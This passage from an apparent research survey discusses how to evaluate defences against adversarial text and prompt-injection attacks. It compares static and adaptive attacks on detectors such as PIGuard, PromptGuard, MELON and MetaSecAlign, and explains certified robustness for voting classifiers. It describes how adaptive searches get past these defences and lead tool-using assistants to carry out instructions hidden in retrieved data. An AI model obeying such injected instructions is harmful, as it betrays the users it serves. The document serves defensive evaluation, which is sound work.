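The two published success rates are not comparable, because the 19% is relative to the undefended classifier's clean accuracy and the 6% is relative to the defended classifier's. The last row uses the defended classifier's clean accuracy for both. The aware attacker still does worse, and accuracy under attack was higher against it in all 36 combinations of classifier, dataset and attack.

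An attacker who knows about a defence can always ignore that knowledge and run the standard attack, so the knowledge can't make the best possible attack weaker. An aware attacker's success rate should therefore be at least the 14% that the unaware attacker achieved. The aware attack's lower success rate means that it made poor use of what the attacker knew.

On the attacker's private copy, the aware attack reduced accuracy from 81% to 18%. But it had found texts that the vote misclassified for one random set of 30 samples. When the real system drew new samples, accuracy was back at 80%, and in 100 further draws on the same texts it never fell below 75%. The defence clearly withstands these texts. A better attack would look for texts that the vote tends to misclassify across many draws, and the published experiments don't show how often it would succeed.

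Using 30 samples instead of 100 to save computing time also complicates the comparison. With 30 samples, the standard error of the vote share can reach 9 percentage points, compared with 5 for 100 samples. The larger error makes the final vote less reliable, but it also gives the attack poorer guidance. A test with the same texts and 100 samples in both conditions would separate the effect of the attacker's knowledge from that of sample size.

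### SemRoDe and a change of search method

Formento, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *SemRoDe*, began by asking what an attacker who knew about their defence would do. SemRoDe makes adversarial versions of some training texts, then trains the classifier to represent the altered and unaltered texts similarly. Its training attack, like TextFooler, ranks words by importance and replaces them in that order.

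Formento and colleagues first tested SemRoDe against other kinds of edit. It raised BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 48.0% to 58.8% under character insertions, and from 36.0% to 51.0% under punctuation insertions. But these attacks were much weaker than TextFooler against the model without the defence, so they are not a severe test.

They then kept the word substitutions and changed the search method. These are the accuracies under attack, in percent.

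| Search method | No defence | SemRoDe | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's, with words ranked first | 13.8 | 39.0 | 25.2 |
| Particle swarm | 13.6 | 38.6 | 25.0 |
| Beam search | 15.6 | 28.2 | 12.6 |
| Greedy search without the initial ranking | 10.2 | 27.4 | 17.2 |

Beam search did slightly less damage than TextFooler to the undefended model, but much more to the defended one. A generally stronger attack should have done more damage to both, so SemRoDe seems to have adapted partly to the search method used in training. Formento and colleagues suggest making the training examples more varied.

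The defence still helped against every search method, but under beam search it led ordinary adversarial training by only 4.6 points (28.2% versus 23.6%). Formento and colleagues ran each experiment once, on 500 texts, so this lead could be partly due to chance.

The test found a weakness that swapping one greedy attack for another would probably have missed. But it used only existing attacks and searches, and none had an objective that targeted the similar internal representations SemRoDe relies on. Formento and colleagues also report results for each search method separately, so the share of reviews that survive all four could be well below 27.4%.

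### Defences against prompt injection

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past all 12 language-model defences they tested. Their success rates were above 90% for most of the defences, although most of the papers that introduced them had reported rates near zero. Four of the 12 are detectors. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard are classifiers built on BERT-style models, and Google's Model Armor is a commercial product whose design is not public. The other eight change the prompt, train the language model itself or rely on a hidden check.

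He, Wang and colleagues compared static and adaptive attacks on seven defences in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (June 2026). The attacks targeted an assistant, built on the language model Qwen3-4B, that used tools for tasks such as banking and travel. An attack succeeded if the assistant carried out an instruction hidden in the data it retrieved. The static attacks used fixed templates, while the adaptive attacks revised each injection based on how the system responded. The table gives the success rate of the most successful attack of each kind, in percent.

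| Defence | How it works | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.2 | 57.5 |
| PromptGuard | Classifier | 31.2 | 57.5 |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 5.7 | 50.0 |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 45.7 | 52.5 |
| Sandwiching | Repeats the user's task | 25.5 | 27.5 |
| DataSentinel | Hidden check | 33.6 | 50.0 |
| MELON | Hidden check | 6.0 | 30.0 |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the language model | 4.5 | 25.0 |
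| Average of the seven defences | | 21.7 | 41.8 |

The average almost doubles, but the two columns come from different sets of test cases. He and colleagues ran the static attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40, which they had chosen because the undefended assistant was vulnerable to them. Attack success against the undefended assistant also rose, by 11.3 points, so adaptation can't explain all of the 20.1-point increase against the defences.

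Comparing each defence with the undefended assistant on the same cases avoids most of this problem. Static attacks succeeded 40.5 percentage points less often against PIGuard than against the undefended assistant. Adaptive attacks succeeded 7.5 points less often, a difference of 3 cases out of 40. PromptGuard's advantage fell from 15 points under static attacks to zero under adaptive attacks.

The averages over all the attacks show the same pattern. For the undefended assistant, the average success rate was 33.3% with static attacks and 32.1% with adaptive ones. For PIGuard it rose from 3.3% to 33.8%, and for PromptGuard from 10.3% to 27.9%. The choice of vulnerable cases is unlikely to explain these increases, because even if it had tripled PIGuard's static rate, that rate would have been only about 10%.

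He and colleagues use "adaptive" more broadly than the definition at the start of this section. Their six attacks are general-purpose methods that they ran anew against each defence, so they are closer to regenerated attacks. One of them, a genetic search, also receives a description of the defence, and it was the most successful attack in every row of the table. Attacks designed by hand for each defence might have succeeded more often.

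The same caution applies to RETA, a new defence from He and colleagues that trains the language model to check whether each action serves the user's task. None of the six attacks succeeded on more than 3 of the 40 Qwen3-4B cases. This is the best result in the comparison, but 3 out of 40 is compatible with a true success rate of about 3% to 20%. Also, nobody in this test designed an attack to target RETA's reasoning step.

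### Objections to adaptive tests

Adaptive tests take a lot of computation. The genetic search could run the assistant up to 200 times per case, which is up to 8,000 runs for 40 cases and would be up to 84,000 for all 420. A static attack needs one run per case. The Sample Shielding experiments also used smaller samples to limit computation.

A small adaptive test can refute a strong claim of robustness. If an attack succeeds in 20 of 40 cases, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 35% to 65%, which rules out a rate near zero on similar cases. Forty cases are far too few to rank defences that differ by a few percentage points.

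Tests are also hard to standardise when the attack is different for each defence. Nasr and colleagues' search attack succeeded in 96% of cases against MetaSecAlign and 71% against PIGuard. A genetic search by He and colleagues, based on that attack's default settings and run on the same benchmark, succeeded in 25% of cases against MetaSecAlign and 50% against PIGuard. MetaSecAlign was easier to break than PIGuard in the first study but harder in the second. Differences in the language models, the test cases and the amount of searching may all have contributed to the lower rates.

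A common set of regenerated attacks is therefore better for ranking defences, while adaptive attacks are better for testing whether a particular defence does what its developers claim. A paper can report both, as long as it doesn't present the adaptive results as a fair ranking.

Researchers have tried to automate adaptive testing. In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao and colleagues (2021) had a program assemble an attack for each image defence from a set of building blocks. This saves work and gives every defence a similar search, but the program can only use the building blocks in the set. A year earlier, Tramèr and colleagues had argued that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each one has to be carefully adjusted to the defence.

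Nasr and colleagues consider automated attacks useful for finding weaknesses, but don't think surviving one proves that a defence is robust. On a selection of their tests, the search attack succeeded 69% of the time, while human participants in a public competition collectively succeeded every time. The competition had more than 500 participants, so this doesn't show that a typical person does better than the program.

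These results also show how much a robustness score can depend on the evaluator's skill. Developers know their defence best, but after months of work they may not try very hard to break it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends that they do their best to prove themselves wrong.

Independent evaluators have less reason than a defence's developers to want it to succeed. They need the code, the trained weights and an easy way to submit texts to the classifier, all of which Nasr and colleagues urge developers to provide. An unsuccessful attack is more informative if the evaluators report how long they worked, what they tried and which other defences they have broken with similar methods.

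Secrets about how a defence works tend to get out, and security engineers have assumed since the 19th century that an attacker knows the design. Some developers object that an adaptive test gives the attacker too much knowledge, since real attackers rarely have the code, but hiding the design may protect less than expected. Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded against MELON in 76% of cases without any knowledge of the defence, and in 95% with full knowledge.

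If limited access is part of the defence, as when a company hides the classifier's confidence scores, the developers should also test against an attacker with that limited access. A classifier that is robust against a fully informed attacker is also robust against a less informed one within the same limits, but the reverse is not true.

### What a certificate covers

A certificate doesn't depend on the evaluator's skill, but it holds only for the edits that its proof covers.

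The proof is short for a defence that classifies random samples of the words and takes a vote. Let p be the share of all possible samples of the original text that the classifier labels correctly. An attacker then replaces d words. This affects only the samples that contain at least one replaced word. If those make up a share Δ of all samples, then even if the classifier gets every one of them wrong,

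share of correct votes after the attack ≥ p − Δ.

The answer can't change as long as p − Δ is above one half. If the text has n words and each sample keeps k of them, then

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n. For a text of 100 words, this gives the following requirements.

| Words kept in each sample | Words replaced | Samples affected (Δ) | Share of correct votes needed before the attack |
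|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 30% | Over 80% |
| 30 | 2 | 51% | Not possible |
| 5 | 1 | 5% | Over 55% |
| 5 | 10 | 42% | Over 92% |

Sample Shielding keeps 30% of the words, so this proof could cover only one replaced word, while the attacks in its tests typically changed about 10% of the words. The defence may still withstand two replaced words, because the proof counts every sample that contains a replaced word as wrong. For the proof to cover ten replaced words, the defence could keep only about 5 words in 100, and five random words from a film review often don't show whether the reviewer liked the film. Guarantees that cover more replaced words therefore tend to lower clean accuracy.

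A system can't classify every possible sample of a long text, so it estimates p from a few thousand samples, and the certificate holds with a stated level of confidence. Formento and colleagues note that certified methods remain hard to apply to large models.

The voting proof covers replacements with any words, so the defender doesn't need to know which synonyms the attacker will use. But it guarantees only that the classifier's answer stays the same, even if the new words reverse the review's meaning and the answer should change. It doesn't cover inserted or deleted words, or more replacements than the set limit.

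For a prompt-injection detector, the guarantee would apply to small changes to an injection that the detector already flags. An attacker could instead write a completely new injection, which the guarantee would not cover, so the developers would still need adaptive tests.
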